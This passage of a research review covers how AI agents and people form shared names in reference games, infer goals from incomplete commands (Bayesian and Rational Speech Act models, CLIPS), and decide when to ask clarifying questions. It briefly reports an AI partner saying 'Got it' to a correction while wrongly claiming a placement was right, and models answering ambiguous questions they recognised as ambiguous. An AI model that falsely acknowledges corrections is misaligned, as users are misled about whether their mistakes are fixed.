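The human helpers behaved like the directors in the older experiments as long as they could see the board. The AI helper's word count also fell without a shared view, but Poelitz and colleagues attribute this to the model doing less to clarify. A falling word count is therefore weak evidence that a pair has developed a shorthand.

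Most of GPT-4.1's phrases for the pieces never appeared in its partner's messages, and it kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" when "the checkerboard" would have done. The clearest convergence came when GPT-4.1 was the worker and mentioned the identification numbers that its software used to move the pieces. Some people adopted these numbers, typing commands such as "put ID0 on 0,0". These commands are quick to type, but the person has to remember the numbers or scroll back to find them.

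The experiment included no pairs of two people, so the comparison with human partners rests on earlier research.

### Old names and ignored corrections

The transcripts from both studies show what goes wrong. In one of Zeng, Li and colleagues' pairs, a human director describes a basket shaped like a rabbit as having red eyes. The AI matcher asks whether it has little feet. The director adopts this detail and by the fourth round has dropped the eyes, calling it "the front facing rabbit with feet". The matcher confirms "the front-facing rabbit with red eyes and little feet". It has the right basket but has brought back a detail the director had stopped using, which the director has to read and check again.

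Another transcript shows a more serious failure. An AI director and a human matcher spend two rounds working out how to tell two similar baskets apart, and the matcher places the right one both times. In the third round, the director describes a different basket, with a lid shaped like a cat's head. In the fourth, it describes one that the matcher has already placed. The matcher points this out, and the director replies "Got it" but wrongly says that the basket is correct for the current position too. A human pair facing the same two baskets could refer to "the one we worked hard on last time".

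Poelitz and colleagues found similar exchanges. In one, a worker who has just placed a piece asks, "is that right?" The AI helper replies that it cannot see the worker's progress and moves on to the next piece, when it could have asked the worker to describe the board. In another session, a person tells the AI worker to add a cream piece with horizontal lines and then rotate it by 90 degrees. In the next puzzle, the person asks for the same piece and has to ask for the rotation again. Poelitz and colleagues count this as forgetting a repair. That may be a little harsh, because nobody had said the rotation would carry over, though a human worker might at least have asked.

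Elliptical commands depend on the same memory of what the pair has agreed. Suppose a player asks for a chopped tomato, changes the order to an onion, and later says "one more". Both vegetables are in the dialogue history, and an agent that uses the replaced order will chop a tomato when the player wants an onion. The agent therefore has to find an earlier command that could supply the missing words and check that it still stands. An agent that says "got it" to a correction but changes nothing causes a similar problem, because the player believes the mistake is fixed and bases the next short command on that belief.

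### Newer models and added instructions

Zeng, Li and colleagues tried several changes with pairs of AI models, running each version once or twice. With a simpler prompt, accuracy still fell from 100% to 75%. When GPT-5.2 did more reasoning before each message, accuracy in the last round was between 92% and 100%, compared with 77% in the main experiment. That looks like a real improvement, but one or two runs are too few to be sure. The pairs still used more than 1,100 words in every round. Pairing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 gave worse results than pairing it with itself.

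In their follow-up, Zeng, Paige and colleagues kept the images from earlier rounds in the prompt and ran 40 sessions, each pairing two copies of GPT-5.2 or two of the newer GPT-5.5. Accuracy was high throughout, which suggests that the missing images had caused much of the earlier decline. The models still wrote far more than people do. When told to be concise but informative, GPT-5.2 pairs used an average of 1,251 words per round and GPT-5.5 pairs used 710, and these counts fell only modestly over time.

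A direct order to shorten the descriptions worked much better, cutting the totals by 63% for GPT-5.2 and 76% for GPT-5.5, whose directors arrived at labels such as "rect picnic" and "tall cylinder". In the fifth round, GPT-5.5 pairs were 97.5% accurate and GPT-5.2 pairs 92.5%. The models can evidently use short names, but the general advice was not enough to make them use their shared history to say less. The two prompts also differed in other ways, including output format, so the order to be brief may not account for the whole difference.

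These sessions had no human partners, and human partners make a large difference. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had human pairs, GPT-5 pairs and mixed pairs take turns describing ten tangrams, each of which came up five times. Human pairs improved from 81% to 93% accuracy while their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. GPT-5 pairs improved from 56% to 99%, but their descriptions only shortened from 58 words to 56. Mixed pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%, with descriptions of about 30 words.

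In the first experiment, GPT-5 mostly described geometry, while people mostly said what a figure looked like. Jones and colleagues then told GPT-5 to write very short descriptions, shorten them further as the game went on, and use comparisons such as "leaping dancer". With these instructions, messages in mixed pairs were about as short as those between people, and accuracy improved. Mixed pairs still made more mistakes than human pairs and reused fewer of their earlier words. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did very well. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to interpret the figures in similar ways before they can settle on a name, and that two copies of one model do so from the start.

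Two copies of a model may produce the same names without having agreed on them. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 human pairs. They also created artificial pairs by matching rounds from two different pairs describing the same tangram at a similar stage. Real human partners shared wording far more often than artificial ones. With GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs, so the overlap did not depend on having worked together. But shared training can't fully explain Jones and colleagues' results, because their AI pairs had it from the start and were still only 56% accurate in the first round.

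Models can also be trained to shorten names. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained models on examples of people shortening their references. The models improved but still did worse than people. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, trained a model without such examples. They had it write four descriptions of an image, checked which ones let a second model pick the right image, and trained the first model to prefer the shortest that worked.

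In games with human listeners, the trained model's descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over the game while the listeners became more accurate. By the last repetition, people also responded faster to this model than to the versions without this training. The model needed to be rewarded for both success and brevity. A model trained only to succeed wrote slightly longer messages as the game went on, and when a model was trained only to be brief, a simulated listener's accuracy was close to chance. The human listeners could only click on an image, so these games do not test whether the model would accept a better name from its partner or act on a correction.

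## Inferring the goal behind an incomplete command

An agent can often fill in missing words from the dialogue history or from a name the pair has agreed on, but sometimes nothing said earlier supplies them. Suppose a person laying a table puts out three plates and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" No one has mentioned a number, so the agent has to work out what the person is trying to do to know that it should bring three of each.

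People interpret an incomplete command by pragmatic inference, which means working out what a speaker means from the words, the situation and the speaker's likely reasons for choosing those words. Cognitive scientists have expressed this inference as a calculation that treats the goal as unknown and the command as evidence about it.

### The listener's rule

The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in the light of new evidence:

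L(goal | words) ∝ S(words | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability of the goal before the person spoke. S(words | goal) is the probability that a person with that goal would choose those words. L(goal | words) is the posterior, the probability of the goal after the listener hears them. ∝ means "is proportional to", so the listener multiplies P(goal) by S(words | goal) for each goal, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1.

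Suppose a kitchen agent hears "one more" and considers three goals. The numbers here are only for illustration.

| Goal | Prior | Chance of saying "one more" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another tomato | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| A lettuce | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Another soup | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

After the command, lettuce drops from the second most likely goal to the least likely, because a person who wanted lettuce would probably have named it.

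### The speaker's rule

The listener needs to know how likely each goal was to produce those words. The Rational Speech Act framework supplies a rule for this, which Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out in its standard form:

S(words | goal) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(goal | words) − cost(words)])

L₀ is an imaginary literal listener who takes words at face value. The first term in the brackets is high when the words would lead that listener to the right goal. The second is a penalty for effort. *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (2018) notes that this penalty can be larger for longer utterances. The number α controls how reliably the speaker picks the utterance with the best balance of clarity and effort. The speaker chooses at random when α is 0 and nearly always picks the best utterance when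 α is high.

Scontras and colleagues illustrate the rule with a speaker who must use a single word to pick out a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. If the speaker wants the blue circle, "circle" always identifies it, while "blue" does so only half the time, so when α is 1 the speaker says "circle" twice as often as "blue". If the speaker wants the blue square, "blue" and "square" work equally well. A listener who hears "blue" and reasons this way gives the blue square a probability of 0.6 and the blue circle 0.4, because a speaker who wanted the circle would more likely have said "circle".

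The same rule can produce the probabilities in the table for the kitchen example. Suppose a simple listener considers only the last exchange, which was about tomatoes, and takes "one more" to mean a tomato with probability 0.917, a soup with 0.057 and a lettuce with 0.026. Suppose also that a full command such as "chop one more lettuce" is unambiguous but carries a penalty 1.47 higher than the short one. With α at 1, the full command gets a weight of exp(−1.47), or 0.23. A person who wants a tomato then says "one more" with probability 0.917 / (0.917 + 0.23), which is 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.2 for a person who wants a soup and 0.1 for one who wants a lettuce.

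Now suppose the person is in a hurry, and the extra cost of the full command rises to 3. The person would say "one more" 34% of the time when wanting a lettuce and 53% of the time when wanting a soup. The posterior for the tomato falls from 0.85 to 0.69, although the words are the same. A short command from a hurried person is weaker evidence, since that person would shorten almost anything. (A designer can also turn the speaker's rule around and use it to choose the agent's own alerts.)

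### Adding what the person does

The person's actions are evidence too. Suppose that, just after saying "one more", the person fetches a lettuce and sets it beside the agent's chopping board. The chance of that action is, say, 0.05 if the person wants a tomato, 0.7 for a lettuce and 0.1 for another soup. The agent multiplies the earlier products by these chances and gets 0.020, 0.021 and 0.004. The posteriors are then 0.44 for the tomato, 0.47 for the lettuce and 0.09 for the soup. The lettuce has moved from last place to first, but the top two are so close that the agent might do better to ask.

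This multiplication treats the words and the action as independent evidence once the goal is fixed, which can be wrong. If the person said only "one more" because the lettuce on the counter would make the meaning obvious, the chance of those words given a lettuce was much higher than 0.1, and the agent should be more confident of the lettuce than the calculation suggests.

### How CLIPS combines words and actions

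In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), an agent based on these principles. Inverse planning means reasoning backwards from what someone does to the goal that would make it sensible.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the situation as a goal assistance game. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant share one reward, but only the person knows at the start what earns it (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, *AssistanceZero*, 2025). Because the reward depends on the real goal, the assistant gains nothing by merely seeming helpful. In a goal assistance game, the goal is an end state, such as the person holding the red gem, and the person can speak as well as act. Computing the best strategy for both players at once is intractable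 in general, so CLIPS assumes a particular model of the person and works out how to help someone who behaves that way.

CLIPS models the person as a cooperative planner. For each possible goal, it computes a joint plan of what the person will do and what the person expects the agent to do. It assumes that the person usually picks good actions but sometimes makes mistakes, so the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−βQ). Here Q is the expected cost of reaching the goal after taking that action, and β, like α in the speaker's rule, sets how reliably the person chooses well.

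The person may also describe part of the plan aloud. CLIPS looks ahead through the joint plan, selects the actions people tend to mention, such as handing over a key or unlocking a door, and forms commands from small subsets of them. For each command, a language model estimates how likely the person would be to word it the way they did. Its prompt contains examples that pair formal commands with sentences, such as a command to hand over a blue key with "Hand me the blue key." The language model is used only for these estimates, not to infer the goal. CLIPS adds up the estimates over all the commands that a plan could have produced.

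CLIPS allows for commands that mention only part of a plan, so it can handle requests that ask for too little. In one problem, the player asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS picks up both.

CLIPS then updates the weight of each goal by multiplying it by the probability of the sentence and the probability of the person's actions. It leaves out its own actions because counting its own inaction as evidence might lead it to infer that the person had chosen a goal that needed no help.

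Finally, the agent chooses the action with the lowest expected cost:

a* = argmin Σ wᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)

Here wᵢ is the weight of possibility i, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the expected cost of reaching that goal if the agent takes action a in state s. The agent can help without settling on one goal. In one maze, the player asks it to unlock a red door when there are two. The first leads only to the blue gem, the more likely goal according to CLIPS, and the second leads to both the blue and green gems. CLIPS unlocks the second door. In a longer version of the paper, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compare this with an agent that samples one goal according to its probability and pursues it. That agent unlocks the first, riskier door 66% of the time.

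However, the formula scores each action as if the agent will know the goal from the next step on. It therefore gives no value to an action whose only benefit is information, so CLIPS never asks a question.

### Tests against people and simpler methods

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in Doors, Keys & Gems, a maze game in which a person wants one of four gems and the agent can fetch keys or unlock doors. In each problem, the person makes some moves and gives one instruction. Another 25 problems came from VirtualHome, a household simulator, where the agent had to infer the person's goal from 6 to 12 possibilities, such as setting a table for three. The forks and knives example comes from one of the VirtualHome problems.

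For comparison, the researchers ran versions of CLIPS that used only the person's words or only their actions. They also tested a literal listener, which tried to satisfy the instruction as worded and as efficiently as possible, ignoring the person's goal and earlier moves. They gave GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could take images, a picture of the maze with the same rules and instruction that the human raters received. Each of the 100 raters judged 15 maze problems, choosing which gems the player might want and which keys or doors the agent should deal with.

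| Method (maze game) | Probability given to the true gem | Share of chosen help that was right | Correlation with average rater on how to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Human raters | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Literal listener | – | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.11 |

With four gems, random guessing would give the true one a probability of 0.25, so GPT-4V and the actions-only version did little better than chance. Even a perfect reasoner could not have reached 1.0, because some problems leave the goal ambiguous. CLIPS's judgments about the goal correlated with the average rating at 0.93, compared with 0.85 for a typical rater, so CLIPS was closer to the group's view than most raters were.

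In VirtualHome, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. The table-setting example shows why combining words and actions helps so much, since the number comes from the plates and the type of cutlery from the sentence. Across both settings, plans made with the other methods took 1.26 to 1.68 times as many steps as those made with CLIPS.

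Those step counts come from a simulated person who followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes. Real people might divide the work differently or change their minds, so the advantage could be smaller with them. The raters' judgments are better evidence that the inferences resemble human ones, but the raters watched the game rather than playing it with the agent.

### How the 2024 baselines have aged

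GPT-4V's result is weak evidence about today's language models because much of its trouble was with reading the picture. In the longer version of their paper, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues show that the model invented labels for objects and missed which gems were behind which doors, but otherwise reasoned fairly sensibly about keys and doors.

By mid-2025 a stronger model had closed most of the gap. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) compared models' goal judgments with people's in 30 two-player mazes from the same family of games. The correlation with human judgments was 0.81 for OpenAI's o3, 0.36 for GPT-4o, and 0.78 for LIRAS, the team's own inverse-planning system. Judgments from two halves of the human group correlated at only 0.73, so neither o3 nor LIRAS had much room to improve.

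But when the rules changed so that one key could open several doors, o3's correlation in single-player mazes fell to 0.52, while LIRAS stayed at 0.75. In one such maze, people judged two gems about equally likely to be the goal because the key the player was heading for could now open the way to both. The other models still picked only one gem.

Planning was another suspected weakness of GPT-4V, and newer models have largely overcome it. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning tasks with the goal stated. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best conventional planner 234, though the planner needed far less computing power. GPT-4.1 had solved only 20. Planning is one of the main abilities that inverse planning requires, but these tasks did not test whether the models could infer a goal.

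The literal listener did badly because its designers withheld the person's actions from it. It still shows how much an agent loses by ignoring those actions, but it no longer resembles how a current language model handles an instruction and its context.

### What the method requires

CLIPS can only infer a goal that is on its list. If the person in the kitchen wants a clean plate and the list contains only tomato, lettuce and soup, the probabilities of those three goals will still add up to 1, and the agent may be confident that the person wants a tomato. Someone also has to specify the rules of the environment and the kinds of action worth mentioning.

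The list also has to be short, because CLIPS works through every combination of goal, plan and command. In the maze game, a command could contain up to three actions. Doubling the number of actions worth mentioning from 20 to 40 raises the number of possible sets of one to three actions from 1,350 to 10,700, before CLIPS discards many unlikely ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that full enumeration becomes impractical in larger settings and suggest concentrating the computation on the most promising possibilities.

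The assumption that people plan sensibly caused the one wrong inference in the maze problems. The player had moved inefficiently for the real goal, so CLIPS inferred a different goal and confidently gave the wrong help. In the main test, it had to stop updating its beliefs after the instruction. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues let it keep watching the player, all the help it chose in the maze game was right. An agent can therefore use later actions to correct a wrong first inference, unless it has already done something irreversible.

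Later systems relax some of these requirements. LIRAS uses a language model to write the formal rules and possible goals from a description of the game, and a separate program then does the Bayesian calculation. When Ying and colleagues had the language model draw the conclusions from the same formal description instead, the correlation in the two-player mazes dropped from 0.78 to 0.53. LIRAS still needs a clear description of what the players can do.

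An agent can also infer goals without a fixed list of candidates. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI, a method in which a language model proposes goals and revises them as the work goes on. For example, a person says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and boils water. BALI generates pasta and rice as possible goals and favors pasta, and its confidence rises when the person puts pasta in the pot. The language model also scores how well each goal fits the evidence and how useful each possible action would be. In cooking tasks, BALI made significantly fewer mistakes than methods that used only language or only actions. But its scores are the model's ratings of relevance and may not behave like probabilities. BALI also cannot infer the right dish if the model never proposes it.

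Laidlaw and colleagues built an assistant for tasks with too many possible goals to list. It helps build houses in the block-building game Minecraft, where more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals are possible; earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. A neural network predicts the likely blocks and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. A simulated builder working alone completed 71% of the house with 200 block actions. Together, the builder and the assistant completed 80%, and the builder used 158 actions.

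Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human. It also learned from corrections. After it built some walls too high, the player broke one block, and the assistant removed the rest of the extra layer. However, it took no spoken or typed commands, and it needed extensive training in this one game, including a realistic model of how people build.

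### Inferring the goal directly from text

A simpler design has a language model state the goal, given the situation and the instruction. The Overcooked agent of Liu, Yu and colleagues does this when its slow model writes out the player's intention. This design needs no list of goals and accepts any wording. However, it lacks the explicit probabilities that let CLIPS choose a door suited to two gems at once, unless the language model can supply reliable ones.

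Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, tested this design in Doors, Keys & Gems with an agent called Tomcat. In one scenario, the player walks up to a red door and says, "Can you get the red key?" The gem is behind both that door and a yellow one, so a good helper brings both keys. Of the 20 scenarios, 12 had incomplete or ambiguous instructions. With seven worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well as 52 human participants. GPT-4o had done poorly on Ying and colleagues' mazes, which it had to read from images, so a clear text description and worked examples may make a large difference.

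Results are much worse when there are more objects to choose from. HandMeThat is a text-only test in which a person carries out part of a household task and then asks a robot for something. Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *CEMIR vs. FISER*, ran 400 of its episodes, with one attempt at each. GPT-5 found the right object 81% to 83% of the time when the instruction could be taken literally. When it had to infer the goal from the person's earlier actions, its success rate fell to 18%, and at the two hardest levels it was 7% to 8%.

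Each range covers two ways of prompting the model, neither of which was significantly better. One had the model reason about the person's goal before choosing actions, and the other added generated descriptions and pictures of each step. A perfect score at the hardest level is impossible because some requests there can't be settled without knowing the person's preferences. The fall to 18% is more informative, because at that level the earlier actions are supposed to reveal the goal. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, and Hosseynzadeh and colleagues did not run CLIPS on these episodes, so it is still unclear how explicit and direct inference compare in larger settings.

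Direct inference also depends on a model of the speaker, even if only an implicit one. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested models on building instructions that left out details. One simulated speaker, Pragmatic Pia, expected the listener to fill these in from context, and the models did so in 89% to 98% of cases. Another, Literal Lisa, did not mean the extra details that context suggested. With her, the models still favoured the contextual reading but began to mix in erratic actions, as if guessing. In the speaker's rule, the probabilities of Lisa's words given each goal differ from Pia's, and the agent has to learn them from Lisa's reactions instead of assuming that she talks like Pia.

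## Deciding whether to ask or to act

Even a good inference usually leaves some doubt about what the person wants. The agent can act on the most likely interpretation, or it can ask a clarifying question, which takes the person's time but may prevent a mistake.

### When a question is worth its cost

The basic rule is to ask when

chance of a wrong reading × cost of acting on it > cost of the question

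Suppose an agent has redesigned a sign-up page and the developer types "now do the same for the login page". The agent thinks "the same" means the new layout, but the developer might also want the new password checks. If the agent builds the wrong thing, the developer loses 20 minutes finding and fixing the mistake, whereas reading and answering a question takes 2 minutes.

| Agent's confidence in its reading | Expected loss from acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
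|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.30 × 20 = 6 minutes | 2 minutes | Ask |
| 95% | 0.05 × 20 = 1 minute | 2 minutes | Act |

Suppose asking a question takes 2 minutes and acting on the wrong interpretation of a command wastes 20. If the AI is 70% confident in its interpretation, asking saves 4 minutes on average. At 95% confidence, asking wastes 1 minute on average. The break-even point is 90%, where the expected loss from acting without asking is 2 minutes, the same time it takes to ask.

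The dialogue history can make an agent confident enough to act without asking. An agent that sees only the latest message might be 70% sure what the developer wants. If the developer wrote an hour earlier, "I only care about how these pages look for now," an agent that still has that message might be 95% sure and can start work without making the developer repeat themselves.

The rule sometimes favours acting even when the agent is very unsure. In the kitchen example, lettuce had a probability of 0.47 and tomato 0.44. Chopping takes about three seconds, so acting on the more likely reading loses only about 1.6 seconds on average (0.53 × 3), less than it takes to ask and get an answer. Unless an order is about to expire, the agent should start on the lettuce and let the player correct it. An email to a customer is different because nobody can unsend it. If a wrong email would do damage equivalent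 to more than 200 minutes of work, a 1% doubt justifies a 2-minute question.

How long a question delays the work also depends on the time of day. A developer who is still at the keyboard can answer in two minutes, but a question asked after the developer has gone to bed may hold up the work until morning. An agent that expects to run overnight therefore has good reason to look for unclear points before the developer leaves.

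Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the rule a general form:

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

VoI(q) = Σ p(y | q) V(b_y) − V(b)

Here θ is something the user might want, b(θ) is its probability, and U(θ, a) is how good action a would be if the user wanted θ. V(b) is the expected result of taking the best action now. For each possible answer y to question q, the agent computes its new beliefs, b_y, and the best result it could then expect. VoI(q), the value of information, is the average improvement over V(b). The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's VoI and asks the question with the highest remaining value. If no question scores above zero, it acts.

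In the login example at 70% confidence, acting now loses 6 minutes on average. A question whose answer resolves the ambiguity would save those 6 minutes, or 4 after subtracting the 2 minutes for asking. A vaguer question that only sometimes resolves the ambiguity would save less.

Dong and colleagues had a language model estimate how likely each goal is, predict the answers to several multiple-choice questions, and re-estimate the goals after each predicted answer. One test mixed two guessing games. Naming the right animal earned 1 point, and naming the right disease from a patient's chat with a doctor earned 10. Many agents ask whenever their confidence is below a fixed threshold, so they treat the two games alike even though a correct diagnosis is worth ten times as many points. When each question deducted 0.01 points, their value-of-information agent scored 14.14 and the best threshold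 agent scored 11.49. Across four kinds of task and a range of question penalties, Dong and colleagues' method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. It still relies on the model's own probabilities, so an overconfident model will ask too few questions.

### Choosing the question by information gain

An agent that decides to ask must also choose what to ask. It can compare questions by information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the goal. Information theory measures uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits, where p is the probability of each possible goal. Entropy is 0 when one goal is certain and 1 bit when two goals are equally likely.

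With probabilities of 0.47 for lettuce, 0.44 for tomato and 0.09 for soup, the kitchen agent's uncertainty is 1.35 bits. Three possible questions differ widely in how much of it they remove:

| Question | Expected information gain |
|---|---|
| "One more what?" | 1.35 bits |
| "Do you want a lettuce?" | 1.00 bit |
| "Do you want another soup?" | 0.44 bits |

The question about soup is the least useful because the answer will probably be no, and the agent will still have to choose between lettuce and tomato.

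Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, apply the idea to simulated customer service, where nobody could list every goal a customer might have. They avoid the full calculation by training a small model, the clarifier, on conversations in which the true goal G* is known. Its reward for asking question Q and receiving answer A is

R = (1/L) × [log P(G* | x, Q, A) − log P(G* | x)]

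where x is the conversation so far and L is the length of the written goal. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the model assign the true goal a higher probability. After 200 training steps the average reward was about 0.15, which means that each piece of the goal's text became roughly 16% more probable. Staying silent earns exactly 0, and a question that only adds confusion earns less than that, so the clarifier learns to ask only when the answer is likely to help. During training, the simulated customer gave details only in response to specific questions. Otherwise the clarifier could have earned its reward with "Can you tell me more?"

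Deng and colleagues then attached the clarifier to five agents. Average success on shopping and airline tasks rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, and the average task took 0.3 more steps. The clarifier asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger model without the training asked 2.6 and slightly lowered the success rate, to 23.0%. Raising the limit on questions stopped helping after a point, and success sometimes fell, perhaps because the extra exchanges distracted the agent.

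One of the agents could gain little from clarification. It completed 15.4% of tasks from vague requests, 17.8% with the clarifier, and only 18% when it received the customer's full intent at the start. Asking questions made up for nearly all of the loss caused by vagueness, and the remaining failures had other causes.

Unlike the value of information, information gain counts any reduction in uncertainty, even about details that make no difference to what the agent should do. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built a test around this distinction in *From Questions to Decisions*. In each of its 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or nurses, an operator knows facts that are missing from the request and the records. Because the tasks are mathematical optimization problems, a program can calculate whether each fact changes the best plan.

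In one task, an agent plans a blend of ingredients for candy after the prices of glucose syrup and maltose have changed. The new glucose syrup price lowers the profit without changing the best blend, but the new maltose price changes the blend. Asking about either price would remove uncertainty, but only asking about maltose would improve the decision. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so they favored the useful facts only slightly.

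The same tasks also show a problem with methods that estimate the value of one question at a time. In a task about door-to-door rides, learning that each ride has a 25-minute limit changes the best plan only if the agent also knows the other hidden facts. An agent that knows only the records and looks one question ahead could therefore give a question about the limit a value of zero and never ask it.

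### What asking adds in coding tasks

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse an agent performs when it doesn't ask questions. They took 500 real reports of software problems, called issues, from a standard coding benchmark that checks each repair by running the program's own tests. Each model worked in three settings. In the first, it received the full issue. In the second, it received a version that GPT-4o had shortened by removing details such as error messages. In the third, it received the shortened version but could question a simulated user, also GPT-4o, who had the full issue and the locations of the faulty files.

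Asking questions improved every model's results, by up to 74% over working from the shortened issue without asking. The 74% is a relative gain, so a model that had fixed 100 issues would fix 174. With questions, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 89% of its performance on the full issues, Claude Sonnet 3.5 up to 80%, and Llama 3.1 70B only 54%.

The instructions in this experiment required the models to ask questions. Without such instructions, they almost never asked, even when most of the issue's content had been removed. The results therefore show how much answers help an agent that asks, but they would overstate what a user would gain from the same models in normal use.

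The models also asked different kinds of questions. The two Sonnet models read the code first, then asked an average of about four questions about things they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder asked six, some about details that were in the code. When the user told it which file to edit, it often searched for the file anyway, and it fixed slightly fewer issues with this information (52%) than without it (55%).

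Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the shortened issues contained fewer code snippets, error messages and links than issues that people had naturally left incomplete. A real user's vague report may therefore give the agent more information than the shortened issues did, in which case asking a question would add less.

### Recognising a gap and answering anyway

A separate experiment in Ambig-SWE tested whether models could tell when they needed to ask. Each model received either a full or a shortened issue, without being told which, and one of three instructions that encouraged questions to different degrees.

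| Model and encouragement | Correct choices | Asked about a full issue | Failed to ask about a shortened issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, mild | 74% | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 89% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 84% | 24% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, strong | 52% | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any | 50% | 0% | 100% |

Sonnet 4 correctly chose whether to ask on 89% of issues. The 89% of full-information performance that it recovered in the other experiment is a separate measure. Llama asked about nearly everything and Qwen asked about nothing, and both were about as accurate as random guessing.

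A model may fail to ask for clarification because it hasn't noticed an ambiguity, or because it has noticed and answers anyway. Su and Cardie (2026) found evidence of the second in *Knowing but Not Showing*. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", a role that different actresses played in the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models were simply given the questions, their answer rates were usually above 95%. Even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Adding Wikipedia passages made the answers more accurate and the clarification questions even rarer.

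The models' apparent knowledge may partly reflect a tendency to call questions ambiguous, since most of them also mislabelled many clear ones. GPT-4 rarely made that mistake, but it recognised at most 27% of the ambiguous questions. The prompts in the other condition asked for an answer, which discourages clarifying questions. Guessing which Annie the user means is also often reasonable under the ask-or-act rule, since a wrong guess adds only one more message. The same tendency to guess matters more when an agent is doing work that takes hours. All ten models are also old by now, the newest being GPT-4.1.

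Su and Cardie suggest that training causes the habit, because human raters tend to reward answers. Other researchers have tried to change it with better prompts. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that a single confidence score mixes two kinds of doubt. An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure because hundreds of shirts fit the request or because the user never gave a size, and only the missing size calls for a question. Matsnev has the agent rate its confidence in the next action and its doubt about the request separately, and ask the user a question when that doubt passes a threshold.

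In a simulated household where half the tasks lacked details, this raised the F1 score for asking by an average of 73% across five models, compared with using a single confidence score. A high F1 score means the agent asked in most of the cases that needed a question and in few of the others.

Prompting did much worse in Li, Wu and Meng (2026), *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, which tested a small model on questions about financial tables. One prompt made the model ask for clarification every time, which lowered the quality of its answers. Another let it choose whether to ask, and it asked for clarification on about 41% of the clear questions and 33% of the ambiguous ones, when it should have asked more often about the ambiguous ones.

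Li, Wu and Meng then trained the model with separate rewards for when and how to ask. The model gained 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question and lost 0.3 for answering one without asking or for asking about a clear one. It earned a further reward if the user's reply made the correct answer more probable. The trained model did much better, asking about 87% of the ambiguous questions, though it still asked needlessly about 26% of the clear ones.

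### Asking fewer questions that people can answer

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained CLARITI, a coding clarifier, to ask about details that matter and that a user is likely to know. They first removed different kinds of information from 700 issue descriptions and examined which removals were associated with failure. Error messages and other signs of what had gone wrong seemed to matter most, though the estimates were too uncertain to rank the categories firmly.

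They then compared questions whose answers were in the full issue with questions whose answers weren't. Users can usually respond to "Share the stack trace" (the list of steps the program was running when it failed), but few could answer "What is the middleware execution order?", which concerns the program's internal workings. CLARITI's training rewarded questions about important information that users could provide, and penalised repeated or generic questions.

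In the test, each clarifier questioned a simulated user about 250 shortened issues before the same coding agent began work.

| Clarifier | Issues fixed | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

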